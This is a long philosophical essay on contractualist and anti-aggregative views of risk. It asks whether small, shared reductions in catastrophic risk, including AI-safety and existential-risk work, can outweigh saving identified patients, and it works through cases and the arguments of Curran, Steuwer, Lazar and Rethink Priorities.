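Ex ante, all one million people have a claim against the pill and nobody has a claim in favour of it. Ex post, the person who would die without it has a much stronger claim than anyone who would feel sick from it. Both views seem to capture something important, since the pill is in nobody's interest beforehand but will save someone's life.

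Expected value and the ex ante view imply the same choice here. If each person's nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, a million people's nausea is worse than one death. In Arthur's case, expected value and the non-aggregative ex ante view imply different choices, because the people facing the small risks are no longer the ones who would bear the burden of removing them.

In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) discusses a related conflict that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose identified, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John argues that ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

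### Malaria nets or existential risk

The research organisation Rethink Priorities applied the ex ante view to charitable giving in *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023). It argued that contractualism generally ranks charities like the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bednets, above work on existential risk, even when that work has a higher expected value.

The argument has three steps. Contractualism recommends preventing a few grave harms over many trivial ones. It also recommends large reductions in a few people's risk of death over tiny reductions in many people's risk. Finally, bednets lower some people's risk of death by much more than existential-risk work lowers anyone's.

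According to Rethink Priorities, a contractualist donor should maximise something like "the relevant strength-weighted moral claims that are addressed per dollar spent". A person's claim is weaker the less likely the donor is to help them. Its report doesn't calculate this measure for any charity. The report's main figures are Toby Ord's estimates of extinction risk, which are one in a million for an asteroid strike and one in 30 for the largest human-made threat other than AI. It also cites the common assumption that efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by one basis point, or one in 10,000.

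It isn't clear how to apply that last figure. An absolute reduction of one in 10,000 would lower everyone's risk by 100 micromorts, but a project to stop asteroids couldn't achieve this, because the entire asteroid risk is only one micromort. If the figure instead means a ten-thousandth of the existing risk, a one-in-30 threat falls by about three micromorts.

If a bednet lowers a child's risk of death by one in a thousand, or 1,000 micromorts, the child's claim is ten times as strong as a claim to a 100-micromort reduction and about 300 times as strong as a claim to a three-micromort one. The gap is far wider for a donor with limited funds. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, it could cost $40 billion to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by one basis point, so a million dollars would lower each person's risk by a four-hundredth of a micromort.

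Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI risk would be the better choice if the risk to people alive today were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough. It doubts that most people's estimates are that high, and points to massive disagreement about the odds.

The report also covers fates worse than death. Someone whose chance of fifty years of torture, followed by death, could be lowered from 0.0002 to 0.0001 might have a stronger claim to help than someone whose chance of dying now could be lowered from 0.2 to 0.1. The reduction is a thousand times smaller, but the harm may be more than a thousand times worse.

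The ex ante formula therefore allows a bad enough fate to make up for any probability, however small, even though it never adds different people's claims. Rethink Priorities suggests that contractualists could dismiss low enough probabilities as irrelevant. Contractualists discount harms to work out what people can reasonably justify to one another, so they needn't follow expected value theory completely. But they would then have to say where the threshold lies, which is difficult.

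One serious reply to the report is that its argument also counts against bednets. AMF slightly lowers the risk of death for many children, without picking out those who would otherwise die. Suppose a dying patient needs an operation that costs as much as nets for a million children. On the figures above, her claim is 1,000 times as strong as any child's, so a non-aggregative donor should pay for the operation, even though the nets would save about 1,000 lives.

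A defender could say that the donor should rank only the options she is seriously considering, which may not include the operation. Partial aggregation might also help. The report allows, for example, that a contractualist may remove a 0.49 risk of death from each of 1,000 people instead of a 0.5 risk from one person. Nets could then beat the operation if the children's claims were relevant to the patient's.

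However, another of the report's examples makes this difficult. Amy has a one-in-two chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a one-in-100 chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy would save half a life, but Rethink Priorities thinks Amy's claim probably wins. If a one-in-100 risk of death doesn't count against a one-in-two risk, it is hard to see how a one-in-1,000 risk could count against certain death.

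A contractualist could also reject the ex ante view. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that Scanlon himself judges claims ex post, but cites Curran's argument that judging them ex post leads to the same practical conclusion.

### Identified and statistical lives

The problem with bednets is an example of a more general problem about identified and statistical lives. A life is identified when a particular person will die without help. Lives are statistical when some members of a larger group will almost certainly die, but nobody knows which ones.

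In Curran's Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent risk of developing a fatal disease, and an inexpensive pill would remove that risk. One man already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can't afford both. If the risks are independent, the pill will almost certainly save about 5,000 people, but the man's claim is still 20,000 times as strong as any of theirs.

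| Choice | Risk reduction for each person in the smaller group | Risk reduction for each person in the larger group | Ratio of claims | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patients or 100 million citizens | almost 1 | 0.0000005 | 2,000,000 to 1 | 10 or 50 |
| One man or 100 million people (Chancy Treatment) | 0.99999 | 0.00005 | 20,000 to 1 | 1 or 5,000 |
| One operation or nets for a million children | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 or 1,000 |
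| Amy or 200 others | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 to 1 | 0.5 or 2 |

A non-aggregative ex ante view favours the smaller group every time. On this view, the man in Chancy Treatment has a strong claim because his risk is so much higher than anyone else's. His claim would be just as strong if he were anonymous, so the view is not quite the same as the common tendency to care more about victims with names and faces.

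The verdict is still very hard to accept. Curran notes that Chancy Treatment resembles many public health policies that governments already carry out. The verdict would also be the same if the man stood to lose only a finger. If that is an eighth as bad as death, his claim is still 2,500 times as strong as anyone else's.

The rule can also discourage people from looking for someone who needs help more. Suppose a charity is certain to help Ann unless it investigates whether Beth or Carl needs help more. If each of the three is equally likely to need help most, investigating lowers Ann's chance of getting it from 1 to 1/3, while raising Beth's and Carl's only from 0 to 1/3. Under the rule, Ann therefore has the strongest claim, and the charity shouldn't investigate. But if the charity considers Beth first and Carl only later, the rule allows both steps. The first lowers Ann's chance from 1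 to 1/2 and raises Beth's from 0 to 1/2. The second raises Carl's chance from 0 to 1/3 and lowers Ann's and Beth's by 1/6 each.

Frick responds to the problem of statistical lives by treating ex ante claims as only one part of morality. Other considerations, such as the number of lives at stake, can sometimes outweigh them. This seems sensible, but it means the view gives Arthur's patients much less support. If 5,000 lives can outweigh one man's claim, perhaps 50 expected lives can outweigh the claims of ten patients. We would need to know how much weight the numbers have.

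### Who is the patient in bed three?

The ex ante view also assumes that each person has a definite set of prospects. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to her. A follow-up paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. Someone may know a thing by two names without realising that both refer to it, as ancient astronomers did with the morning star and the evening star.

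The same problem arises in Arthur's case if we also assume that the ten patients live in the country at risk and that he knows them only by their bed numbers. The patient in bed three will almost certainly live if he pays for the treatment and die if he doesn't, so she has a very strong claim.

Suppose Arthur looks at a list of all 100 million citizens' names. As far as he knows, each of them has a 10-in-100-million chance of being one of the patients. Treatment therefore lowers each named person's risk of death by about one in ten million, and the research lowers it by about five in ten million. The patients have by far the strongest claims if Arthur identifies people by bed number, but the research is better for everyone, including the patients, if he identifies them by name.

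Curran requires an ex ante description to refer to the same person whatever the outcome. Names and bed numbers both meet this condition, so it doesn't determine which list Arthur should use. He could choose the descriptions that are most informative about people's needs, which would favour the bed numbers. But in the vaccination case, the most informative description of a child might be "the child whose genotype will make the vaccine fail", and a claim based on that is very close to an ex post one.

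Mahtani's preferred solution is roughly that an option is better for everyone only if this is true under every acceptable set of descriptions. The research would then no longer count as better for everyone, because it is worse for the patient in bed three. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024), a response to Mahtani's later book, objects to this solution. Almost every policy choice involves many rival sets of descriptions, so few policies would be better for everyone under all of them. The solution also gives Arthur no way to compare the patients' claims with the citizens' when the descriptions disagree.

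### The same choice a million times

In *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017), Joe Horton argues against the principle that we should minimise the strongest individual complaint. He thinks it has implausible implications in cases of risk, whether we apply it ex ante or ex post.

This example, which is not Horton's, shows how the ex ante version can go wrong. An official in a city of a million people can either save one resident's finger or protect everyone from a one-in-a-million risk of death. If losing a finger is an eighth as bad as death, the resident's claim is 125,000 times as strong as anyone else's, so under the ex ante version, the official should save the finger.

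Suppose the official faces this choice once for each resident, the risks are independent, and any deaths come only after the last choice. If she saves the finger every time, each resident ends up with a 63 per cent chance of dying. If she instead protects everyone from the risk every time, every resident loses a finger but none dies. Always satisfying the strongest claim therefore makes everyone's prospects much worse.

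If the official judges the whole series as a single policy, everyone would prefer to lose a finger. But when each resident's turn comes, she would have to refuse the person with the strongest claim, which conflicts with Frick's requirement that every action be justifiable at the time. Partial aggregation doesn't clearly help either. Most people would probably think Harry should run a one-in-a-million risk to save a stranger's finger, so the residents' small risks would fail Curran's Sacrifice Test.

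Horton made a related argument against partial aggregation in 2020, using cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk and comes from a conflict between partial aggregation and certain principles about choices over time. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they conflict with common intuitions about when people may favour their own interests. If we applied Wu's reply to the city, we could say that the official was right each time she saved a finger, even though her choices together would kill most of the residents.

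## Judging by who would die in each outcome

Ex ante, the citizens' claims are weak because none of them is in much danger. An ex post view starts from the people who would die in each possible outcome. A citizen who dies in the catastrophe loses as much as a patient who dies untreated, so the citizens' claims may be strong enough to compete with the patients'. But the catastrophe will almost certainly never happen, and the comparison depends heavily on how an ex post view accounts for that.

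### From certain victims to possible ones

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), Steuwer retells a series of cases from Michael Otsuka's *Risking life and limb* (2015). A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government can stop it in one of two ways. Bob Johnson of Florida will lose a leg if it chooses the first, while the second endangers 40 million Californians. In a version called Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball that will kill exactly one of the Californians.

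Each Californian's risk is only one in 40 million, so Bob has the strongest claim ex ante. Otsuka still thinks the government should let Bob lose his leg, because otherwise somebody will certainly die. Sophia Reibetanz defended this kind of reasoning in 1998. On this view, if we know that a policy will kill someone, we can give the victim a full claim against death before we know who she is. We don't have to add up 40 million tiny claims, because one person will suffer the whole loss.

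Almost any activity will kill someone if enough people do it. Barbara Fried argued in 2012 that judging claims ex post would therefore forbid most of ordinary life. If a country allows driving, some people will certainly die in road accidents, and each of them has a stronger claim than any driver who wants to get somewhere faster. Lazar's examples in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* are driving to the shop for popcorn and planting trees beside a highway because they look nice.

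Reibetanz's approach also treats certain harm very differently from nearly certain harm. Suppose a coin toss will harm one of two people and benefit the other. One of them is certain to suffer, so the victim has a full claim. Steuwer points out that the coin might land on its edge and harm nobody. If only certain harms count, this remote possibility removes the claim entirely. The same would happen if Arthur's citizens faced independent risks, because there would be a chance of less than one in 10⁴³ that none of them died, and so no death would be certain.

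Otsuka's solution is to discount each claim by the improbability of the harm. Steuwer identifies the claimants by ranking people within each outcome from worst off to best off. "The worst-off Californian" may be a different person in different outcomes but counts as one claimant, and the strength of the claim depends on how likely the person in that position is to die. In a version of the comet case called Guns, each Californian faces a separate gun with a one-in-40-million chance of firing. The worst-off Californian has a 63 per cent chance of dying, the second worst-off 26 per cent and the third 8 per cent.

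### A hundred deaths or none

Now suppose Arthur's citizens face independent risks. The number of deaths will be close to 100 without the research and close to 50 with it. If we rank the citizens in each outcome, the person in 75th place dies if there are at least 75 deaths. The strength of her claim to the research is the amount by which it lowers the probability of at least 75 deaths.

| Place in the ranking | Chance of dying without the research | Chance of dying with it | Strength of claim |
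|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 50th | almost 100% | 52% | 48% |
| 75th | 99.6% | less than 0.1% | over 99% |
| 100th | 51% | almost 0 | 51% |
| 150th | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The worst-off citizen has practically no claim, because at least one person will die whatever Arthur does. The strongest claims belong to people around 70th place, who will almost certainly die without the research and survive with it. The claims add up to 50 full claims against death, and Curran simplifies the case by treating them as 50 full claims.

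On a partially aggregative view, these claims are clearly strong enough to be weighed against the patients' claims, and there are more of them, so they outweigh the patients' claims. Non-aggregationists reach the same answer if they treat the strongest claims on each side as tied and break ties by numbers, as Scanlon and Kamm do. (Anyone who thinks even the slightest difference in strength is decisive would have to compare the 99.7 per cent figure for the citizen with the strongest claim to the success rate of the patients' procedure.) So if the risks are independent, an ex post anti-aggregationist can fund the research.

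Curran thinks we can't say the same about her original case, even though the research also saves 50 expected lives there. The risk in that case is shared, so no possible outcome contains just 50 deaths, and Arthur can't appeal to 50 people who would die if he treated the patients.

Arthur has to consider 100 million possible victims. They all live or die together, so a citizen's place in the ranking makes no difference. The research lowers each citizen's probability of death by five in ten million, or 0.00005 per cent. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's claim by 99.99995 per cent, but barely discounts each patient's claim against death.

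A discounted claim is exactly as strong as the citizen's ex ante claim. Steuwer finds the same in Gas, a case he adds to Otsuka's series, in which a chemical reaction has a one-in-40-million chance of killing every Californian. When everyone shares the same fate, "the worst-off Californian" is in no more danger than any Californian we could name. Judging ex post therefore makes no difference, and on a non-aggregative view, Arthur should again treat the patients.

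A partially aggregative view would favor the citizens if their claims were relevant, but Curran argues that they aren't. If Arthur treats the patients, he doesn't expect anyone to die as a result, so nobody is likely to suffer the total loss the combined claims represent. She adds that claims this heavily discounted fail the Sacrifice Test, just as tiny ex ante risks did.

### Dividing the country into blocks

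Real risks are often somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. Suppose the country consists of equal blocks, each with its own one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that would kill everyone in that block and no one elsewhere. The research halves the risk in every block. The number of blocks doesn't affect each citizen's risk, the 100 deaths expected without the research, or the 50 lives the research is expected to save.

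With *k* blocks, the chance that anybody dies is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*, where *r* is the risk to each block. The last column gives the strongest discounted claim any citizen has to the research under Steuwer's ranking.

| Blocks | People in each block | Chance of any deaths without the research | Chance of any deaths with it | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% |
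| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 100 | 63% | 39% | 24% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 65% |
| 100 million | 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.7% |

On a non-aggregative view, Arthur should still treat the patients when there are ten million blocks. Somebody is practically certain to die without the research, but no citizen's claim is stronger than 65 per cent, while each patient's is close to 100 per cent. The citizens' claims come close to matching the patients' only when the blocks are so small that the citizens' risks are almost independent.

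Under a partially aggregative view, Arthur can switch to funding the research sooner. Suppose a citizen's claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as a patient's. With 230,000 blocks, the strongest citizen's claim is 9.7 per cent as strong, so no citizen's claim is relevant and Arthur treats the patients. With 240,000 blocks, the strongest is just over 10 per cent. About 417 people have claims of this strength, which add up to around 42 deaths, so Arthur funds the research.

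Any fixed threshold for relevance creates sharp changes like this one, but a claim usually becomes relevant because somebody has slightly more to lose. Here each citizen stands to lose her life in both cases, with the same probability, and the only difference is how many other people would die with her.

### Should correlation change the verdict?

Curran thinks it should. She writes that "mathematical expectations are not normatively significant in and of themselves." They matter only as a guide to what we expect to happen, and so to how we can justify our actions. If the risks are independent, Arthur can tell the ten patients that about fifty other people would have died if he had saved them. If the risk is shared, he can't say this, because he is almost certain that nobody else would have died as a result.

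He could still justify his choice to them by saying that saving them would have left a one-in-two-million chance of 100 million deaths that he could have prevented. This is true, but Curran and her critics disagree about whether it is good enough. Her point about expectations also doesn't answer every argument for multiplying. It works against someone who treats 50 expected lives as a forecast, but Harsanyi's theorem applies to a single gamble and doesn't assume that the expected result will ever happen.

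"What we expect to happen" could also mean several things. Lipsitch (2016) discusses a firm that can reduce the chance of an explosion that is improbable whatever the firm does. The firm's decision will most likely affect nobody, although the expected number of deaths may be large. Lipsitch calls the lives at stake "unpredictable statistical lives" and associates them with probabilities below 50 per cent.

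By the same threshold, Arthur can expect to save someone once there are about 1.4 million blocks of 72 people each, because the research then has an even chance of preventing at least one disaster. But the strongest claim any citizen has at that point is still only 25 per cent, about a quarter as strong as a patient's. So a donor can reasonably expect to save a life even though no citizen's claim is as strong as a patient's. A non-aggregationist who discounts claims would still have to treat the patients.

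Steuwer thinks ex post views face a problem. He argues that a death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die with her, so defenders of these views should treat two risks alike if they differ only in how the same expected number of deaths is spread across outcomes. He calls this Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Wheel, Guns and Gas each have one expected death, so if Bob should lose his leg to protect the Californians in Wheel, he should also lose it in Gas. But after discounting, each Californian's claim in Gas is trivial, and adding up these claims looks like adding up the disappointments of football fans.

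Victor Tadros rejects the idea that such risks are equivalent. Suppose one policy will certainly kill one of two people, while another gives each of them an independent 50 per cent risk of death. Both policies have one expected death, but the second has a 25 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 25 per cent chance of killing both. Tadros would choose the second, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid a situation in which someone is certain to die. He also denies that two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one, since the victims are separate people and nobody suffers a double loss.

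Steuwer replies that this gives us less reason to prevent the second death than the first, which seems unfair to the second victim. He thinks respecting people as separate individuals means giving each death the same weight, whether or not anyone else dies. If he is right, the usual argument against aggregation doesn't support treating shared risks more lightly.

A company sells 100 million bottles of medicine, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being lethal. A safety check would halve that chance. If the bottles are contaminated independently, the check will save about 50 customers, and the strongest claim to it is almost as strong as a claim against certain death. If the company instead mixes all the medicine in a single vat, either every bottle is lethal or none is. Each customer is in as much danger as before, but on Curran's method the strongest claim to a safety check is two million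 times weaker.

Curran could reply that the company has also made it almost certain that nobody will die. That is a real difference, but it is less clear that a customer should accept it as a reason to give her safety less weight. Her own chance of survival hasn't improved, and if she does die, everybody else will die too.

Defenders of ex post views often object that ex ante views neglect statistical lives, but Steuwer points out that ex post views have the same bias in Gas. He favours an ex ante view on which a person who is already doomed has a full claim even if nobody knows who she is, whereas the usual ex ante view considers only people we can identify by name. In a case called Dust, an unidentified Californian has a gene that will make some dust fatal to her, so she has a full claim against its release. In Wheel nobody is doomed yet, so the people at risk have only weak claims. His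 view wouldn't help Arthur's citizens, because no hidden fact makes some of them more likely to die than the rest.

### Discount first, or test relevance first?

Curran discounts the citizens' claims for probability and then asks whether they are relevant. Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to her that an ex post view could reverse the order and compare the harms themselves first. A citizen's death is relevant to a patient's death, so all 100 million claims count. Discounting the claims and adding them up then gives 50 expected deaths against ten, so Arthur should fund the research.

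Curran replies with an example in which routing planes over a remote island would save many passengers a lot of time, but would give the island's only inhabitant a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. If we compare the harms before discounting, the passengers' convenience is too minor to weigh against the islander's death, and we would have to reject the route however small the risk. Curran thinks this would make ex post views unworkably cautious. This objection is also close to Fried's original one, which discounting was supposed to answer.

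Suppose the islander's risk of death is one in a billion and each passenger saves ten minutes. At the earlier figure of 21 minutes of life expectancy per micromort, the risk reduces the islander's life expectancy by a little over one second. If we discount his possible death by its probability before comparing claims, each passenger has a much stronger claim than he does, and it seems absurd to say that the passengers' time doesn't count.

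Lazar's method avoids this result without first discounting every interest for probability. In his ex post version, whether a person has a claim depends on what she would lose in a given outcome, compared with the relevant interests on the other side. He decides which opposing interests are relevant by comparing the actual harms, then discounts those interests for probability and asks whether they outweigh hers.

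Applied to the flight path, this works as follows:

1. The islander would lose his life in a crash. Ten minutes' delay is not relevant to that, so he has a claim.
2. A passenger would lose ten minutes. The islander's death is relevant to this, but after discounting it is only a billionth of a death. That isn't enough to outweigh her ten minutes, so she has a claim too.
3. We discount the islander's claim for its improbability and compare it with the total of the passengers' claims. The passengers win, and the planes may use the route.

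Curran's example therefore shows that relevance can't depend only on a comparison of undiscounted harms, but not that we must discount the citizens' claims before comparing them with the patients'. Under Lazar's procedure, a citizen's death in the catastrophe is relevant to a patient's death, and the citizens' discounted claims add up to 50 deaths, so the research takes priority. It makes no difference whether the deaths would happen together, because Lazar weighs claims in proportion to their probability.

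Lazar goes beyond this version because it still has trouble with repeated risks. One person's headache can outweigh a one-in-100,000 risk of death to someone else. But if we decide on 100,000 such risks together, they add up to one expected death, which no number of headaches may outweigh. The method would therefore forbid many policies whose individual steps it allows.

He responds with a hybrid of the ex ante and ex post views. Each person's claim depends on her own prospects, but we test it against the harms other people would suffer in the possible outcomes, weighted by probability and added up. If that total is greater, it defeats her claim, provided the harms are relevant. In Lazar's example, one person has a 50 per cent chance of dying and ten million others each have a one-in-a-million chance. The hybrid view saves the ten million, because the expected number of deaths among them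 is ten, compared with 0.5 for the one person.

Arthur's choice has almost the same structure, with 50 expected deaths on one side and 10 on the other. This is a fairly complete argument that a partial aggregationist can support preventing catastrophes. She can let Arthur fund the research and still refuse to let anyone die to cure headaches.

But Lazar gives up Curran's method of comparing the people involved one at a time, as well as the order of discounting. He asks how much risk someone would have to accept to prevent a given number of expected deaths. He argues that Curran's approach is incomplete, since it would require someone to run the same risk to save one stranger as to save a billion. A contractualist who thinks all objections must come from individuals can't easily accept Lazar's view, because he adds up other people's interests to decide whether someone has a claim at all.

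Lazar also compares two terrorist attacks that would each kill 100 people on average. One is in an airport lounge and the other is in a subway station, where more people pass through and each is at lower risk. He thinks we have about as much reason to run a risk to prevent one as the other. That seems right, and it suggests that it doesn't matter how many people share the danger. But both attacks will kill people unless someone stops them, so the example doesn't support treating a tiny chance of a huge disaster as equivalent to a certain smaller one.

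Steuwer gives other reasons to doubt that a tiny risk of death always counts against a certain death. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them means calling an ambulance, which exposes other road users to a very small risk of death. If that risk is always relevant, we have to save the other person to avoid it. This seems no better than choosing whom to save in order to spare a stranger a sore throat.

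He also compares small risks with inconvenience to football fans. Missing fifteen minutes of a match may be about as bad as a one-in-40-million risk of death, so the inconvenience to enough fans should be able to outweigh such risks. It could then outweigh 40 million of them, or one expected death, even though it can't outweigh the life of one identified person. Lazar accepts something like this because he wants to allow driving and other activities that will eventually kill someone. Steuwer sees it as a reason to reject the view, since the view treats statistical and identified lives differently.

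In Arthur's case, the two positions can produce another cycle. On Lazar's hybrid view, the research takes priority over saving the patients, and saving the patients takes priority over preventing any number of headaches. But preventing enough headaches seems to take priority over the research, because each citizen should accept half a micromort of risk to spare a vast number of people a headache. Lazar designed the principle for choices between two options, and elsewhere suggests treating such cycles as ties and then choosing whatever does the most good. If Arthur could also cure headaches, that might mean letting the ten patients die to cure them, which is the kind of result the view was meant to prevent.

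In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a different combination that considers both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. It probably wouldn't help Arthur's citizens much, because living with an extra micromort over a lifetime is a very small burden, and the research would remove only half of it.

### When deaths in one disaster count for more

Many people think a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread across separate accidents. Stefánsson compares a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people, with the country's 552 road deaths in 2010. The accident led to two days of national mourning. The regional governor called it a catastrophe, but few people would use that word for a year of ordinary road deaths.

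A regulator could turn this attitude into a rule. For example, it might tolerate accidents that kill ten people once in 100,000 years, but accidents that kill 100 only once in ten million years. The larger accidents kill ten times as many people but must be a hundred times as rare, so the rule allows only a tenth as many expected deaths from them.

Making the citizens' risks shared rather than independent strengthens the case for the research under this kind of catastrophe aversion, but under Curran's discounting it makes their claims too weak to count. In the earlier example of catastrophe aversion, the research was about 25 times as good as the treatment. If the risks were independent, it would be only about five times as good.

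The two views also disagree in a much smaller case. A remote village has two doctors and would struggle to attract replacements. One policy is certain to kill exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to die. The other policy has a 50 per cent chance of killing both and a 50 per cent chance of killing neither. Someone averse to catastrophe will choose the first, because losing both doctors would be a disaster for the village. A non-aggregationist who judges ex post will choose the second, because the strongest claim against it has only half its full strength.

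Ralph Keeney's 1980 work on public risk brings out another conflict, between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risks fairly. Suppose one policy will certainly kill a particular doctor, while another gives each doctor an independent 50 per cent risk. The second distributes the risk more fairly, but it creates a 25 per cent chance of losing both. If *b*₁ is the badness of one death and *b*₂ the badness of two, its expected badness is

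½*b*₁ + ¼*b*₂.

Someone who judges policies by expected badness can prefer the fairer distribution to the certain death only if *b*₂ is less than twice *b*₁. But catastrophe aversion requires two deaths to be more than twice as bad as one. So if badness depends only on the number of deaths, she can't both prefer the fairer distribution and be averse to catastrophe. She could avoid the conflict by counting a policy's unfairness as bad in addition to the deaths.

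The village example also suggests why deaths might matter more when they happen in one disaster. If both doctors die, the other villagers lose their medical care. Stefánsson notes that a loss is often catastrophic because of this kind of damage to the surrounding society. An anti-aggregationist can account for this damage by giving the surviving villagers claims of their own. In Arthur's country, the catastrophe leaves no survivors, so any additional claims would have to come from people living elsewhere or later.

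## Whether many small reductions can be justified together

If anti-aggregative views imply that Arthur should treat his ten patients, they also seem to imply that governments should neglect the risk from volcanoes. Curran raises this problem for her own argument with a case called Natural Disaster. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing everyone there. An expensive engineering project would eliminate the danger. In a faraway city, a patient named Donald will die without an expensive treatment, and there isn't enough money for both.

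The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation and the treatment saves one. But the project lowers each citizen's risk by only one in 2,000, so Donald's claim is about 2,000 times as strong as any of theirs. Judging ex post doesn't strengthen the citizens' claims, because the volcano will kill all of them or none, so each claim is again discounted to 0.05 per cent of full strength. A non-aggregative view therefore requires the government to treat Donald. So does a partially aggregative view, if a one-in-2,000 risk isn't relevant to near-certain death.

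Curran admits that this is hard to accept, since governments seem to have a duty to deal with such dangers even when that takes money away from seriously ill people. She also finds it attractive that ex post views rule out spending money on risks that are already very low, because this blocks Pascal's mugging, but the same feature leaves the city unprotected. She suggests two ways to justify protecting the city without justifying work on catastrophic risks.

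### Judging whole programmes

Curran first suggests judging a whole programme of disaster prevention rather than each project in it. She compares two choices. In the first, Lottery, you can either save one life or take a single ticket in a lottery with *N* tickets. If your ticket wins, you save 100,000 people who would otherwise die. *N* is less than 100,000, so the ticket has the higher expected value, but it will probably lose. An ex post contractualist would save the one life.

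In Grand Lottery, you can either save *X* lives or take one ticket in each of *X* separate lotteries. With enough lotteries, you can reasonably expect at least one win. The claims of the people you would save are then almost as strong as claims against certain death, so an ex post contractualist can take the tickets. Curran thinks a government that protects many places from floods, earthquakes and eruptions is in a similar position, because some of these disasters are very likely to happen eventually.

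She is right that the chance of winning rises as *X* gets closer to *N*, but when the two are equal and large, the chance is still only about 63 per cent, as it was for a million blocks with a one-in-a-million risk each. To reach 95 per cent, *X* has to be about three times *N*. The table applies the formula from the blocks case to projects like the one in Natural Disaster and to donations like Arthur's, assuming that each donation protects a different country from a separate catastrophe.

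| Chance of saving anyone | Volcano projects needed | Donations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 211 | 211,000 |
| 50% | 1,386 | 1.39 million |
| 63% | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 70% | 2,408 | 2.41 million |
| 95% | 5,990 | 5.99 million |

Curran argues that a programme of catastrophic-risk projects would need impractically many of them, and the figures in the right-hand column support her. But the volcano column shows that a programme of volcano projects would also need a great many. The world has enough people for only 830 separate cities of ten million, and protecting each of them from an eruption with a one-in-2,000 chance of happening would give a 34 per cent chance of saving anyone. A real programme could do much better by including more common disasters.

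In a note, Curran mentions a different kind of programme, which is like buying many tickets in the same lottery. For example, a government might pay for several flood defences in one town. Buying every ticket guarantees a win, but a programme against a single risk can save people only if the disaster would otherwise have happened. A second donation like Arthur's could at best remove the remaining five in ten million of his country's risk, so however many donors contribute, together they have at most a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. A programme has to cover many separate risks to have a higher chance.

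Even then, the projects may not succeed or fail independently. Curran notes that work on catastrophic risks often relies on shared assumptions and similar models. If every project depends on the same theory, and that theory has a 60 per cent chance of being right, adding more projects cannot raise the programme's chance of success above 60 per cent.

A further problem arises if the projects only halve the risks. Six million donations like Arthur's would give a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one country, but under Steuwer's ranking of victims the strongest claim in favour of the donations would be only about 53 per cent of full strength. About six countries would be destroyed without the research and about three with it, so some of the victims would probably die either way.

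None of this helps on an ex ante view if the projects protect different people. A citizen living under one volcano is no safer when the government deals with 6,000 others. Projects that protect the same people, however, can together make each person much safer. If a city faced 1,000 independent risks of one in 2,000 each, removing them all would lower each resident's risk of death by 39 percentage points.

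### Rare disasters and unreliable remedies

Curran's second suggestion applies to individual projects. The volcano project has a small chance of saving lives only because an eruption is unlikely, and it will work if the volcano erupts. Her more realistic examples are earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans. But she thinks work on catastrophes in the far future has a small chance of success mainly because we have little control over what happens then.

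This matters to her because the longer a reliable defence stays in place, the more likely it is that someone will need it, whereas waiting doesn't make an unreliable remedy more likely to work.

Curran doesn't say what period the 0.05 per cent covers. If it is an annual risk, the volcano defences would have to last nearly 1,400 years to have an even chance of saving anyone. Defences against a disaster with a 1 per cent annual risk would have to last only 69 years. So her argument works well for earthquake-resistant buildings where earthquakes are frequent, but rather badly for the volcano defences.

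It is also unclear whether all AI safety work counts as an unreliable remedy. The chance that an intervention saves anyone is the probability that the disaster would otherwise happen, multiplied by the probability that the intervention would then prevent it.

| Intervention | Chance of disaster without it | Chance it would prevent the disaster | Chance of saving anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano project | 1 in 2,000 | certain | 1 in 2,000 |
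| Arthur's donation | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 million |
| The same reduction in a 5% risk | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

Arthur's research is a fairly reliable remedy for an extremely rare disaster, so it is more like the volcano project than Curran's distinction suggests. In her 2025 article, Curran says that claims to long-term interventions are weak mainly because we can't control the far future, whether the initial risk is high or low. Her explanation fits the last row well, but in her own example the claims are weak almost entirely because the catastrophe is rare.

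Combining reductions over time doesn't help Arthur much, though, because his country's one-in-a-million risk covers a whole lifetime. Even if every later generation faced the same risk and the research kept halving it, it would take about 1.4 million lifetimes to reach a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Other AI safety work might do better. Suppose engineers develop a way to shut down malfunctioning systems that works nearly every time, and companies use it on thousands of systems. This method could well prevent a serious accident within a few years. Research into controlling much more capable systems that nobody has built yet might never work. Curran's second suggestion could justify the shutdown method without justifying the more speculative research.

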